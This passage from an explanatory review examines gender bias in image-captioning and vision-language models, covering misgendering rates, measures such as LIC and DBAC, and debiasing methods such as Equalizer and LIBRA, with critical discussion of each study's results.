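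Burns and colleagues therefore also tested whether the models used neutral words for the right photographs. They labeled a photograph as gendered if enough of its five annotators had mentioned a gender, and as neutral otherwise. The model trained with extra weight on gender words agreed best with these labels when one mention was enough, while Equalizer agreed best when at least three were needed. Equalizer thus tended to use neutral words where people also avoided naming a gender.

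The model still sometimes wrote "person" for people whose gender was easy to see. For men, the share of correct gender words fell from 75% to 59%, while the share of wrong ones hardly changed. METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 25.2 to 24.3, perhaps because it penalises "person" when the annotators wrote "man".

A more recent method tries to use neutral words only where they are needed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, show a skateboarder of unclear gender whom LLaVA-1.5 described as "a young man". Their method first runs the model on 5,000 pairs of generated images that differ mainly in the person's gender. The differences between the resulting internal vectors reveal a few directions, U, that carry most of the information about gender. The method can then remove these directions from the vector h for a new image:

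h′ = h − UUᵀh

The method replaces a gendered word with a neutral one only if the vector extends just a short way along the main gender direction, which the researchers take as a sign that the image shows gender weakly. The skateboarder became "a person", while a woman in a coat and scarf remained "a woman". The method could fail if a skateboard itself moves the vector far towards "man", because the image would then seem to show gender clearly.

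The error rates in these studies all depend on binary labels taken from captions or from annotators' perception. Nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify, so the tests measure agreement about outward appearance and cannot represent non-binary people. When three people checked a sample of Tang and colleagues' labels, they confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of the labels for men. In most of the remaining photographs, the person's gender was unclear, so some apparent model errors may be disagreements with an annotator who also guessed from the surroundings.

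### How often recent models name the wrong gender

When the person is clearly visible, recent models rarely get their gender wrong. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, asked six open vision-language models to describe COCO photographs of 1,065 women and 1,065 men in one sentence. Depending on the model, they misgendered between 0.09% and 1.78% of the women, and between 0% and 0.47% of the men. Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-3.5-vision each misgendered one woman, but Phi-3.5-vision had fewer chances to do so because it mentioned gender in only 19% of the women's captions, compared with 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

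These rates are far lower than those of the earlier models, but the test was easier. Each photograph showed one person, and the gender in the captions had to agree with a separate human label. The researchers also excluded people whose gender the annotators were unsure about.

The results were much worse when the models had to choose a pronoun, which they can avoid in a caption. For photographs of people at work, Xiang and colleagues supplied the beginning of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave "his" the higher probability for 27.5% of the women and made no errors for men. Phi-3.5-vision gave "her" the higher probability for 13% of the men and made no errors for women.

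Examples in the prompt can also change which gender a model names. The researchers gave the models up to eight captioned photographs before the one to describe. After eight examples of women, Phi-3.5-vision named the wrong gender for 2.9% of men, compared with none when it had no examples. After eight examples of men, it named the wrong gender for 2.3% of women. The effect on pronouns was much larger. In photographs of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples with men, but for 9.7% after eight examples with women.

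Choosing examples that resemble the new photograph did not solve the problem, because the collection had about twice as many men as women. Balancing the collection helped only partly. Replacing the example photographs with generated ones but keeping their captions reduced the gap between women and men in most of the models tested, though the gaps in captions were already small.

The preference for "man" is stronger when the figure is unclear. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or partly hidden people in 15 occupations and asked four models what each person was doing. Three almost always used neutral words, but the fourth, a version of LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male.

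The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female". Every model answered "male" for all the firefighters, but also for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers and 72% to 97% of the babysitters. In the United States, women make up more than 90% of each of these last two groups. The setting still made a difference, since the models answered "male" for only 33% to 58% of the nurses. Like the kitchen photographs, these answers suggest a general preference for "man" that the surroundings can strengthen or weaken. The percentages are not error rates for captions, because the pictures had no correct answer and the question ruled out "person".

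## Adding clothing and objects that fit a gender

A caption can name the right gender and still describe the person wrongly. "Man" or "woman" usually comes near the beginning of a caption, and the model uses it as context for the rest. Gender-to-context bias is the tendency to choose later words because they usually accompany that gender, whether or not the image shows what they describe. Bhargava prints three photographs that a captioning model described as showing "a man in a suit and tie". The men are standing in a bathroom, looking at a laptop and looking at a cell phone, and none of them is wearing a suit or a tie. With women, the model did not mention a suit even when there was one.

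The earlier odds calculation shows how the same garment can get two names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dark garment in the photograph favours "jacket" over "suit" by 2 to 1. If the words "a man in a" favour "suit" by 4 to 1, the final odds are 2 to 1 for "suit". If the words "a woman in a" favour neither, the odds remain 2 to 1 for "jacket".

In COCO's training set, "suit" appears with men 82% of the time, according to Hirota and colleagues. That figure overstates the link between suits and men, because COCO has two to three times as many men as women. After adjusting for this, a suit is only about one and a half to two times as likely in a caption about a man as in one about a woman. A link of that size can still determine which word a model chooses when the garment is hard to see.

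Bhargava also blames the label bias problem. At every step, a captioning model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next words. If only a few words commonly follow "a man in a", each gets a large share, even when none of them fits the image.

One remedy is to train the captioning model on gender-neutral captions, as Bhargava did. She compared this model with an ordinary one whose gender words she replaced afterwards, so any difference had to come from the rest of the caption. On COCO's usual test photographs, the two had almost the same CIDEr score (91.5 for the neutral model and 91.0 for the ordinary one). On 182 photographs with unusual pairings, such as a woman with a snowboard or a man knitting, the neutral model scored 91.3 against 85.3 on the photographs of women and 86.2 against 73.3 on those of men. The set is small, and CIDEr does not count invented objects or clothing,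 but the gain suggests that gender words had been making the rest of the caption worse. Neutral captions do not remove the label bias, since a model can still learn to write "suit" after "a person in a".

### How LIC measures gendered wording

The measures described so far miss most of these errors. The caption "a man in a suit and tie" passes a gender test as long as the person is a man, and CHAIR counts the tie but not the suit. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) therefore proposed a measure that covers the whole sentence. LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning) tests how easily a program can guess a person's gender from the words in the caption that don't state it.

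LIC measures bias amplification, which is how much more stereotyped a model's captions are than the captions it learned from. Burns and colleagues give the example of a word that appears in 60% of training sentences but in 70% of a model's sentences. To find such differences in whole captions, Hirota and colleagues used 10,780 COCO images with gender labels from Zhao and colleagues. The procedure has four steps.

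1. **Hide the gender words.** A program replaces words such as "woman", "waitress", "pregnant", "cowboy" and "his" with a neutral marker, in both the human captions and the model's captions.
2. **Align the vocabularies.** People use many words that a captioning model never produces, and some of these words hint at gender. The program replaces them in the human captions with a marker for an unknown word. Otherwise the human captions would contain extra clues, and the comparison would underestimate what the model adds.
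3. **Train two classifiers.** One learns to guess gender from the human captions and the other from the model's captions. Both learn from equal numbers of images of women and men, 5,966 in all.
4. **Score and subtract.** Each classifier guesses the gender for captions of 662 further images. The researchers repeat the training ten times from different random starting points and average the results.

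The score for a set of N captions is

score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence × correct)

Here "confidence" is the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled gender, and "correct" is 1 if its guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a classifier guesses three of four captions correctly, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.55, or 55 after multiplying by 100. The final measure is

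LIC = score of the model's captions − score of the human captions

An LIC of 0 means that the model's captions reveal gender as much as the human captions do. The model amplifies the bias if the value is positive and reduces it if the value is negative. For the separate scores of the model and human captions, the baseline is 25. A classifier that finds no clues should give each gender a probability of 0.5 and be right half the time, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 after multiplying by 100. This assumes that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier that was right half the time but always 80% confident would score 40 without having found any clues. Subtracting one score from the other removes this distortion only if the two classifiers are equally overconfident.

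The classifier assigned a high probability of "woman" to an OSCAR caption about somebody in a white dress holding an umbrella, and a high probability of "man" to one about a baseball player throwing a ball. It gave probabilities near 0.5 to captions without details typical of either gender.

### Fewer gender errors, but more gendered captions

Hirota and colleagues tested nine models. NIC is the 2014 model of Vinyals and colleagues, SAT is an early attention model, and OSCAR is a transformer with extensive earlier training on images and text. NIC+ is NIC with additional training on photographs of men and women. The last column shows the results of repeating the test with a classifier that includes BERT, a language model already trained on general text.

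| Model | Gender error | CIDEr | Score of its captions | LIC | LIC with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3% | 64.8 | 43.2 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| SAT | 7.3% | 98.3 | 44.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| FC | 10.1% | 98.0 | 46.4 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Att2In | 4.1% | 105.0 | 45.9 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| UpDn | 3.7% | 117.0 | 48.0 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Transformer | 3.6% | 105.3 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| OSCAR | 1.4% | 134.0 | 48.5 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
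| NIC+ | 12.9% | 84.4 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7% | 83.0 | 51.3 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

In the main test, all nine models amplified gender bias. When the test used BERT, NIC no longer did, and the amplification measured for SAT and Att2In was smaller than the variation between training runs.

The human captions already revealed a good deal about gender, scoring between 37.8 and 39.7 against a reference point of 25. OSCAR's captions scored 23.5 points above the reference point, of which 14.3 were also present in the human captions and 9.2 were added by the model.

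OSCAR named the wrong gender least often but had the second-highest LIC, while NIC made the most gender errors and had the lowest LIC. NIC's low LIC doesn't mean its captions are good, because a model that often misreads the picture gives the classifier fewer reliable clues of any kind, including true ones. LIC also tended to be higher for models with better BLEU scores and lower for models with larger vocabularies, but each trend explained only about 15% of the differences in LIC among the nine models.

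### Why correcting the gender word can backfire

Equalizer, the method from Burns and colleagues that trains a model on photographs with the person hidden, reduced NIC+'s gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7%. It also raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of all. LIC rose with both BERT-based classifiers too (from 1.8 to 7.3 and from 5.4 to 8.6). CIDEr hardly changed.

In one example, NIC+ described a woman beside a baby elephant as a man. With Equalizer, the caption became "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog", which corrected the gender but replaced the elephant with a dog and added a bikini. For another photograph, NIC+ described a man and a woman standing next to each other, while the caption with Equalizer was "a man in a suit is holding a laptop".

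Hirota and colleagues suggest that the effort to predict gender correctly may cause this side effect. Equalizer's design could explain how. Its two special losses act only on gender words, so neither penalises a model for writing "suit" because it has just written "man". The model also learns to predict the rest of the human caption from the masked photographs. The mask covers the person's clothes, so the model can predict "dress" only from the surroundings and the earlier words, including "woman". This training could therefore teach a model to name clothes without visual evidence of them, although no experiment has isolated that effect.

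Part of the rise in LIC could also occur even if the model chose clothes the same way as before. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always writes "in a suit" after "man" and "in a dress" after "woman", whatever the photograph shows. If it names the wrong gender for 13 of 100 people, someone who guesses gender from the garments alone will be right for 87 people. If the model then corrects five of those errors, the guesser will be right for 92. LIC goes up because the stereotyped garment matches the person's gender more often, although the model's rule for garments has not changed. This also helps explain how OSCAR can combine few gender errors with a high LIC.

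*ImageCaptioner2* (Bakr, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found the same side effect with a different measure, in which a captioning model predicts the person's gender from the caption and the image with the person masked. On this measure, bias amplification was 3.18 for NIC+ and 5.93 for NIC+ with Equalizer.

### Training an editor on stereotyped captions

Hirota and colleagues built LIBRA, the method that corrected the banana caption, to reduce both kinds of gender bias. It leaves the captioning model unchanged and passes each caption, with the image, to a second model that edits it. They trained the editor on pairs of biased and unbiased captions, which they made by turning human-written captions into stereotyped ones. They did this in three ways, illustrated here with the caption "A man leading a small child on top of a horse".

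- **Swapping the gender word.** A classifier guesses gender from human captions with the gender words hidden. If it guesses wrong, the other words must fit the opposite gender better, so the program swaps the gender word to match them. The example becomes "A woman leading a small child on top of a horse".
- **Refilling hidden words.** The program hides 15% of the words, but never the gender word, and the language model T5 fills the gaps. The program keeps the new sentence only if the classifier now guesses the gender correctly and gives it a probability at least 0.2 higher than before. In the example, the man's horse becomes a motorcycle. The program would reject a change from "dress" to "suit" in a caption about a woman, because it makes her gender harder to guess.
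- **Doing both.** T5 refills some words, and the program then swaps the gender word if the new sentence fits the other gender better. The example becomes "A woman holding a small child on top of a horse".

Further filters remove synonyms and unnatural sentences. The main version of the editor was trained on 114,568 altered captions, half of them refilled and half both refilled and swapped.

During training, the editor learns to reproduce the original human caption from the image and an altered caption with 20% of its words hidden. Hiding words keeps it from simply copying its input. The altered captions also sound plausible, so the editor often needs the image to identify the errors. However, the target caption still contains any guess the human annotator made about the person.

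The table shows the results for nine captioning models before and after editing. ClipCap and GRIT are more recent transformer models. CLIPScore uses a separately trained model to judge how well a caption matches the image, without using human captions. The LIC values are not comparable with those in the previous table. OSCAR, for example, scored 9.2 there but 2.4 here before editing.

| Model | LIC | Gender error | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
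|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 → −0.3 | 23.6% → 5.7% | 58.3 → 72.0 | 65.2 → 71.7 |
| SAT | −0.3 → −1.4 | 9.1% → 3.9% | 94.6 → 95.9 | 72.1 → 73.6 |
| FC | 2.9 → −0.2 | 10.3% → 4.3% | 94.2 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 72.9 |
| Att2In | 1.1 → −0.3 | 5.4% → 4.6% | 102.8 → 101.7 | 72.6 → 73.8 |
| UpDn | 4.7 → 1.5 | 5.6% → 4.5% | 115.1 → 110.1 | 73.8 → 74.6 |
| Transformer | 5.4 → 2.3 | 6.9% → 5.0% | 101.5 → 98.7 | 75.3 → 75.7 |
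| OSCAR | 2.4 → 0.3 | 3.0% → 4.6% | 119.8 → 113.1 | 75.8 → 75.7 |
| ClipCap | 1.1 → −1.5 | 5.6% → 4.5% | 103.7 → 100.6 | 76.6 → 76.0 |
| GRIT | 3.1 → 0.7 | 3.5% → 4.1% | 123.3 → 116.8 | 76.2 → 75.9 |

LIBRA lowered LIC for every model, and for five of them LIC fell below zero, which means their edited captions revealed gender less than the human captions did. On NIC+, Equalizer reduced the gender error from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8, whereas LIBRA reduced the error to 5.1% and LIC to 0.4.

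Many of the edits concern clothing. "A man wearing a suit and a tie" became a man in a shirt and black tie, and a woman in a black and white dress became a woman in a black and white hat. Other edits replaced a typical word with a vaguer one. For example, LIBRA wrote "tennis outfit" where both the annotators and the captioning model had mentioned a tennis player's short skirt. Such a change lowers LIC even if the skirt was there, and it makes the caption less informative.

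The effect on caption quality depends on the measure. CIDEr rose for the three weakest models and fell for the other six, by up to 6.7 points. CLIPScore rose for six models and fell slightly for three. Hirota and colleagues argue that scores based on human captions are lower for less stereotyped wording. In their example, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" in a caption of a man in front of a white truck. COCO's annotators use "posing" mostly for women. The caption's BLEU score fell from 79.6 to 47.5, while its CLIPScore rose from 74.6 to 76.7. The argument is fair but incomplete, because all five annotators had written "standing", and a caption score does not show whether they did so out of habit or because it was the better word.

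LIBRA failed most clearly on OSCAR and GRIT, the two models that already made the fewest gender errors. Its editor added more errors to their captions than it removed. Hirota and colleagues found that many of the new errors in OSCAR's captions involved people whose gender was hard to see. OSCAR had apparently guessed their gender from the surroundings, which usually works on COCO's test photographs. The researchers propose teaching the editor to write "person" in such cases.

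Another possible cause lies in the training data. The altered captions are always more stereotyped than the originals, so an editor can partly succeed by making every caption less typical, whatever the image shows. The researchers print six examples to illustrate gender errors by LIBRA, OSCAR and GRIT, and all six fit this explanation. In each, LIBRA switched to the gender that appears less often in that setting, for instance from a man to a girl on a skateboard and from women to men in a kitchen. Three of the switches were right and three were wrong. Six chosen examples cannot show how often LIBRA makes such switches.

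The researchers also trained an editor on captions with random changes, to test whether the stereotyped ones were necessary. This editor lowered UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, most of the way to LIBRA's 1.5, but it raised UpDn's gender error from 5.6% to 5.9%, while LIBRA lowered it to 4.5%. It lowered OSCAR's LIC only from 2.4 to 2.0, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.3. A general caption editor not designed to reduce bias raised OSCAR's LIC to 5.7. An editor's effect on stereotypes therefore depends heavily on the errors it learns to correct.

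### What LIC cannot show

LIC measures gendered wording whether it is true or false. Suppose ten women in a test set are wearing dresses, and the human captions mention only three of the dresses. A model that correctly mentions all ten makes the women easier to identify as women from the captions, so LIC rises even though every word is accurate. But a model that invents a handbag for every person, man or woman, does not raise LIC, because the handbag doesn't indicate gender.

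LIC is sensitive to verbs as well as objects. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, chose human captions in which beds, frisbees and umbrellas appeared equally often with men and women, but with different verbs. In the captions with beds, for example, 30 of 50 men were lying down and 20 were sitting, and the numbers were reversed for women. The classifier behind LIC detected the difference, while two measures that only count objects did not. But its score did not rise steadily as the imbalance grew. It was 0.65 at 30:20, 0.60 at both 35:15 and 40:10, and 0.72 at 45:5.

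Aligning vocabularies can distort LIC in the other direction. If a captioning model never uses the words "tire" and "diaper", a marker replaces both in the human captions. Captions about a person changing a tire and a person changing a diaper then become identical, and a clue to gender disappears. Nair and colleagues instead replaced each such word with the most similar word in the model's vocabulary. The score of the human captions rose for all 13 models they examined, by an average of 4% or 6% depending on how they measured similarity. The original procedure therefore probably exaggerates how much the models add.

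The ranking of models by LIC also depends on the classifier. Transformer had a slightly lower LIC than UpDn with the main classifier (8.7 and 9.0) but a higher one with BERT (5.9 and 4.7), so small differences between models are not meaningful. The increase caused by Equalizer is more reliable because it appeared with all three classifiers. LIC also does not measure the direction of bias. As Nair and colleagues point out, a caption about a woman holding a knife could come from a model that added the woman or one that added the knife.

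Bakr and colleagues object that LIC ignores the image. To compare LIC and their own measure with human judgement, they had nine models describe about 1,000 generated pictures of people whose gender was not visible, then asked people to guess the gender from the captions. How often people could guess the gender had a correlation of 0.80 with the new measure and 0.54 with LIC. Nine models are few for such a comparison, and the guesses probably depended mainly on words like "man", which both measures hide. The new measure takes the image into account but does not check whether a garment in the caption is actually in the image.

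### No count of invented clothes by gender

No study appears to have counted how often captioning models invent clothes for women compared with men, or for darker-skinned people compared with lighter-skinned people. The invented suits and bikinis in the literature are individual examples, which show that such errors happen but not how often. LIC scores show that models' captions contain more gendered wording than captions written by people, but they don't measure how often models invent clothes.

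*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work, and it measures both gendered wording and invented objects. It compares COCO's human captions with three collections of longer captions that language models wrote or expanded for the same photographs, then trains the captioning model BLIP on each collection. In the table, the human captions have an LIC and a CHAIRs of 0 because the other captions are measured against them.

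| Captions | Average length in tokens | LIC | CHAIRs | LIC of BLIP after training | CHAIRs of BLIP after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.3 | 0 | 0% | 5.5 | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.2 | 3.5% | 6.3 | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 14.3 | 9.2% | 17.3 | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 17.4 | 20.7% | 14.3 | 21.5% |

The longer captions revealed more about gender and named more absent objects, but the invented objects were not necessarily the gendered ones. Longer captions also contain more true details about people, which raise LIC, and the study reports one CHAIR score for women and men combined.

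It does report separate results by gender for real objects that the captions mention. COCO's captions mention nearly the same share of visible handbags for men and women, while the ShareGPT4V captions, which GPT-4V wrote, mention men's handbags much more often than women's. This is the opposite of what a simple stereotype would predict, so counts of invented clothes might also defy stereotypes. NVIDIA's *LOTUS*, a leaderboard for detailed captions, covers hallucination and gender bias as separate criteria. To combine them, researchers would need to label what each person in a set of photographs is wearing, then compare the share of false garments in the captions for each gender.

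## How language priors and social bias reinforce each other

A captioning model can write "man" because a photograph shows a laptop, and then write "suit" because it has just written "man". Studies usually measure social bias and language priors separately, but the two can combine in a single caption because the decoder uses all the words it has already written to predict the next one. Errors can also build up over time when developers train a new model on captions that an older model wrote.

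### How one wrong word leads to another

As an invented example, suppose that a model adds a false suit to 40% of captions after a male word and to 10% after a female word. It describes 200 photographs of women, none of whom is wearing a suit, and calls 50 of them (25%) men. Those 50 captions contain 20 false suits, and the other 150 contain 15. The total is 35, or 17.5% of the women. If the model had named every woman's gender correctly, the figure would have been 10%. In general,

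false suits for women = f + e × (m − f)

where f and m are the rates after female and male words, and e is the share of women whom the model calls men. The second term disappears if the model makes no gender errors, or if the gender word has no effect on the clothing.

The two errors also occur together more often than they would by chance. In the example, 20 captions describe a woman as a man in a suit, but only about 9 would if the errors were unrelated.

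An error rate of 25% is realistic for an older model. Att, the attention model that Tang and colleagues tried to correct, mislabeled 25.1% of women as men on their balanced test. The 40% and 10% figures are not based on measurements, because nobody has counted invented clothes in this way. For recent models and clearly visible people, the added harm would be small. When Xiang and colleagues gave the models no example captions, the highest error rate for women on COCO photographs was 1.78%, which would raise the rate of false suits from 10% to about 10.5%.

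Correcting the gender word in a caption can increase false mentions of clothing. Suppose a model invents a dress in 10% of captions with a male word and 40% of those with a female word. If it calls a quarter of the women men, it invents dresses for 32.5% of the women. Correcting those errors raises the figure to 40%. The same effect may contribute to Equalizer's higher LIC.

The example assumes that the gender word causes the model to mention a suit that isn't in the image. In a real photograph, a desk and a laptop might make both "man" and "suit" more likely. The two errors would then appear together even if neither word influenced the other. Telling these explanations apart requires keeping the photograph the same and changing only the gender word in the caption.

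Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, did this with VL-BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words in a caption using both the image and the remaining text. They chose six objects: a purse, a briefcase, an apron, a suit, wine and beer. For each one they collected six photographs with men and six with women. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "The person is carrying a …", and the researchers replaced "person" with "man" or "woman". Their score for the effect of the word "woman" is

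score = ln [ p(object | "woman", image) / p(object | "person", image) ]

A score of 0 means that the word made no difference, and a score of 0.69 means that it doubled the object's probability.

For the same photographs, "purse" became much more likely after "woman" and much less likely after "man". The gender word also considerably affected the scores for "briefcase", "apron" and "beer". The scores for "suit" and "wine" were similar for both genders, so this test does not support the idea that "man" by itself leads to "suit". The test used only 12 photographs, and VL-BERT is not one of the models that invented suits, but the result is a reason not to assume that every stereotype works the same way.

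In another test, Srinivasan and Bisk kept "person" in the sentence and compared photographs of men with photographs of women. Women in the image raised the model's confidence in "purse" and "apron" more than men did, and men raised its confidence in "briefcase" and "beer" more than women did. The image can have a similar effect to the word. This comparison is less strict because the photographs differ in more than the person's gender.

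In one of the printed cases, the association of "purse" with women outweighed the object in a photograph of a man holding a purse. The researchers selected the printed cases as illustrations, so these cases do not show how often this happens. VL-BERT also filled only one gap in an otherwise complete sentence, which is easier to control than a caption that a model writes from scratch.

The researchers then tested more objects without images, using 40 that most of the ten people they surveyed considered typical of men or of women. VL-BERT's gender associations mostly matched these opinions. Compared with BERT, which had learned from text alone, VL-BERT associated most of the objects more strongly with men, so in this case learning from images and captions shifted the text model's stereotypes rather than correcting them.

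### Whether the bias comes from the image or the words

Tang and colleagues argue that gender errors come mainly from the visual side of a captioning model. In their data, the gender word is on average the second word of a nine-word caption. It usually follows "a" or "the", which don't indicate the person's gender. They contrast this with "in a suit", which a model can learn to write after "man" regardless of the image.

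Earlier words in a caption seldom reveal who is in the photograph, but a language prior can still influence which gendered word a model chooses. COCO's captions mention men more often than women, so a model can learn that "man" is more likely than "woman" after "a". If the model gets little evidence of gender from the image, it may then write "man" even when the photograph shows a woman.

Hirota and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion. They hid the object most strongly associated with a gender, the person, or both, and then had SAT and OSCAR caption the altered images. The table shows how the captions scored in the first half of the LIC calculation, where a classifier that finds no gender clues scores about 25.

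| What the researchers hid | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The most gendered object | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Nothing (human captions) | 39.3 | 39.3 |

When the person and the object were both hidden, the scores were still 12.2 and 14.0 points above 25. Hirota and colleagues concluded that the language model itself produces a large portion of the bias. In one example, a man and his bicycle were both hidden, but the caption still strongly suggested a man.

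This conclusion does not follow from the scores. If a caption depended only on the language prior, it would be the same for every photograph, and no classifier could tell the women's captions from the men's. Unless the classifier was overconfident, a score above 25 means that something in the remaining image was still related to gender. A language prior can make such a clue easier to detect, but it cannot supply the clue. For example, a truck in the background might lead the model to write "man", and that word might lead to "in a hat".

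The masks left several possible clues in place. They removed only one kind of object, so the rest of the room or street remained. For SAT, the mask followed the person's outline, which may reveal hair, clothing or posture. For OSCAR, the researchers deleted the vectors of regions that overlapped the person or object by more than half, so regions with a smaller overlap still reached the decoder.

A second reason for caution is in the last row of the table, where human captions of the complete photographs scored 39.3. The captions of the masked images therefore revealed gender no more than the human captions did. Hiding the person removed most of the bias that SAT and OSCAR had shown beyond that of the human captions. The remaining wording could still be stereotyped, but it is not evidence that the models amplified bias.

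The two studies also measure different things. Tang and colleagues count wrong gender words, while Hirota and colleagues remove the gender words and examine the rest of the caption. Both could be partly right, because a model may choose "man" or "woman" mainly from the image, including misleading surroundings, and then choose some of the following words because of that gender word. Neither study tested this by changing the gender word while keeping the image the same, the method Srinivasan and Bisk used.

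Skin colour is a useful comparison with gender because captions rarely name it, so there is usually no word like "man" to influence the rest of the sentence. Hirota and colleagues repeated their LIC test with images of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All nine models amplified the differences, with LIC values of 4.5 to 8.6, compared with 3.7 to 11.8 for gender. Equalizer, which had raised the value for gender, left the value for skin colour about the same (7.6 before and 7.2 after). Amplification apparently does not require a word that names the group, but the evidence is weaker than for gender because the test had only 220 images and the values fell to between 0.3 and 4.3 when the classifier included a retrained BERT.

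### Measuring the two directions separately

LIC does not separate bias from gender to object from bias in the other direction, so Nair and colleagues designed DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning) to measure each one. For the direction from gender to object, it first calculates the strength of the link in a set of captions:

strength = Q × P(object) / P(gender)

Q measures how well a classifier guesses the person's gender from a caption with the gender words hidden. P(object) is how often the captions mention the object, and P(gender) is the share of images with that gender. The formula imitates Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a gender given an object into the probability of an object given a gender. DBAC then compares the model's captions with the human ones:

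DBAC = (model strength − human strength) / (model strength + human strength)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means amplification. For the direction from object to gender, the method hides the object words, and the classifier predicts the objects from the rest of the caption.

In an invented example, women appear in 30% of the images. Human captions mention knives 2% of the time and give a Q of 0.60, so the strength is 0.60 × 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.040. A model's captions mention knives 3% of the time and give a Q of 0.66, so the strength is 0.66 × 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.066. DBAC is 0.026 / 0.106, or about 0.25.

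Bayes' rule would require the probability of the whole sentence, which is not well defined, so Nair and colleagues approximate it with the probability of the object. This treats the object as the only relevant part of the sentence. They acknowledge that DBAC can be too high or too low if other words also reveal gender.

Their own test shows that DBAC can detect bias in verbs. It used captions about beds, frisbees and umbrellas in which only the verbs differed between men and women. In the four versions of the test, someone who knew only the verb could guess the gender correctly 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. DBAC's scores for the human captions were close to these rates, at 0.64, 0.73, 0.80 and 0.89, while the LIC scores were not. The classifier, which takes the whole caption as input, detected the verbs. The approximation affects a different part of the formula, which adjusts for how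 common the objects are.

Nair and colleagues also tested whether objects influence the gender a model assigns to people. They covered the people in photographs and had BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, describe what remained. They used Grad-CAM to estimate how much of the evidence for the person's gender came from outside the person. The table gives DBAC and LIC multiplied by 100.

| What the researchers covered | Evidence from outside the person | DBAC (object to gender) | LIC |
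|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.8% | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Part of the person | 69.8% | 17.3 | 9.0 |
| The whole person | 72.2% | 28.8 | 10.8 |
| A rectangle around the person | 74.8% | 33.4 | 0.1 |

As the person disappeared, BLIP relied more on the surroundings, and DBAC rose each time. LIC did not rise each time, which Nair and colleagues present as a weakness, but it isn't necessarily one. LIC measures how much the caption's other words reveal about gender, and those words may reveal less when the person is hidden.

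The last two rows also help interpret the experiment by Hirota and colleagues. LIC was still 10.8 when the mask followed the person's outline, but it fell almost to zero when a rectangle covered the outline and whatever else was near the person. The outline, or objects such as those in the person's hands, had probably revealed the person's gender. SAT's images had the same kind of outline. Nair and colleagues object for a similar reason to the measure in *ImageCaptioner2*, which treats masked images as free of gender bias, although earlier research had shown that such images still contain clues to gender.

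In the main comparison of 13 models, DBAC was positive for eight models from object to gender and negative for all 13 from gender to object. Nair and colleagues conclude that the models became fairer in choosing objects for a given gender but that many became more biased in guessing gender from objects. Three of the models were not trained on COCO's captions, so their scores measure difference from those captions rather than amplification.

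A negative DBAC score alone does not justify calling a model "fairer", because the score can also fall when the model mentions an object less often. If a model mentions knives half as often as people do and Q stays the same, DBAC is (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1), or −0.33, even if the knives are linked to gender exactly as before. This may have happened with BLIP. Its score from gender to object was −34, but its LIC was positive in the masking experiment, which means its captions revealed gender more than the human ones did.

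DBAC scores give some support to the earlier finding about Equalizer. From object to gender, the score was 27.4 for NIC and 25.5 for NIC+ with Equalizer. From gender to object, it rose from −43.7 to −8.9, which suggests that Equalizer made objects depend more on gender. However, NIC+ had additional training on photographs of men and women, so the comparison does not isolate Equalizer's effect.

Some of the results are inconsistent. BLIP's object-to-gender score is 10.0 in the main results but −10.0 in the appendix, and the signs for Att2In are also reversed. Eight models have positive scores either way. The choice of classifier can also matter. NIC+ with Equalizer scored between 14 and 35 with six text encoders trained from scratch, but slightly below zero with all four encoders pretrained on other text. DBAC varied less than LIC within each group of encoders, but it still depends on which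 encoder is used.

### Training on captions that models wrote

A false detail has a longer effect if the caption becomes training data. Developers increasingly replace short human captions with language-model captions that are longer and describe more of the image. Hirota and colleagues call such captions "enriched" in their 2024 study of ShareGPT4V, FuseCap and CapsFusion. GPT-4V wrote the ShareGPT4V captions directly from the images. ChatGPT wrote the other two sets by combining the original captions with the output of object detectors and other vision models (FuseCap) or with captions from BLIP (CapsFusion).

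The human caption for one photograph is "A girl is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk." The ShareGPT4V version adds a man on a couch in the background, who is not in the photograph, and says that his presence "suggests a family setting". The language model can infer the family setting from the invented man, and a model trained on this caption would learn both errors. CHAIR would not count the man as an invented person, because the girl is already a person in the image. The other two collections contain similar cases. FuseCap adds a smiling man to a photograph of a woman eating dinner, and CapsFusion adds a little girl eating a sandwich to one of a boy at a counter.

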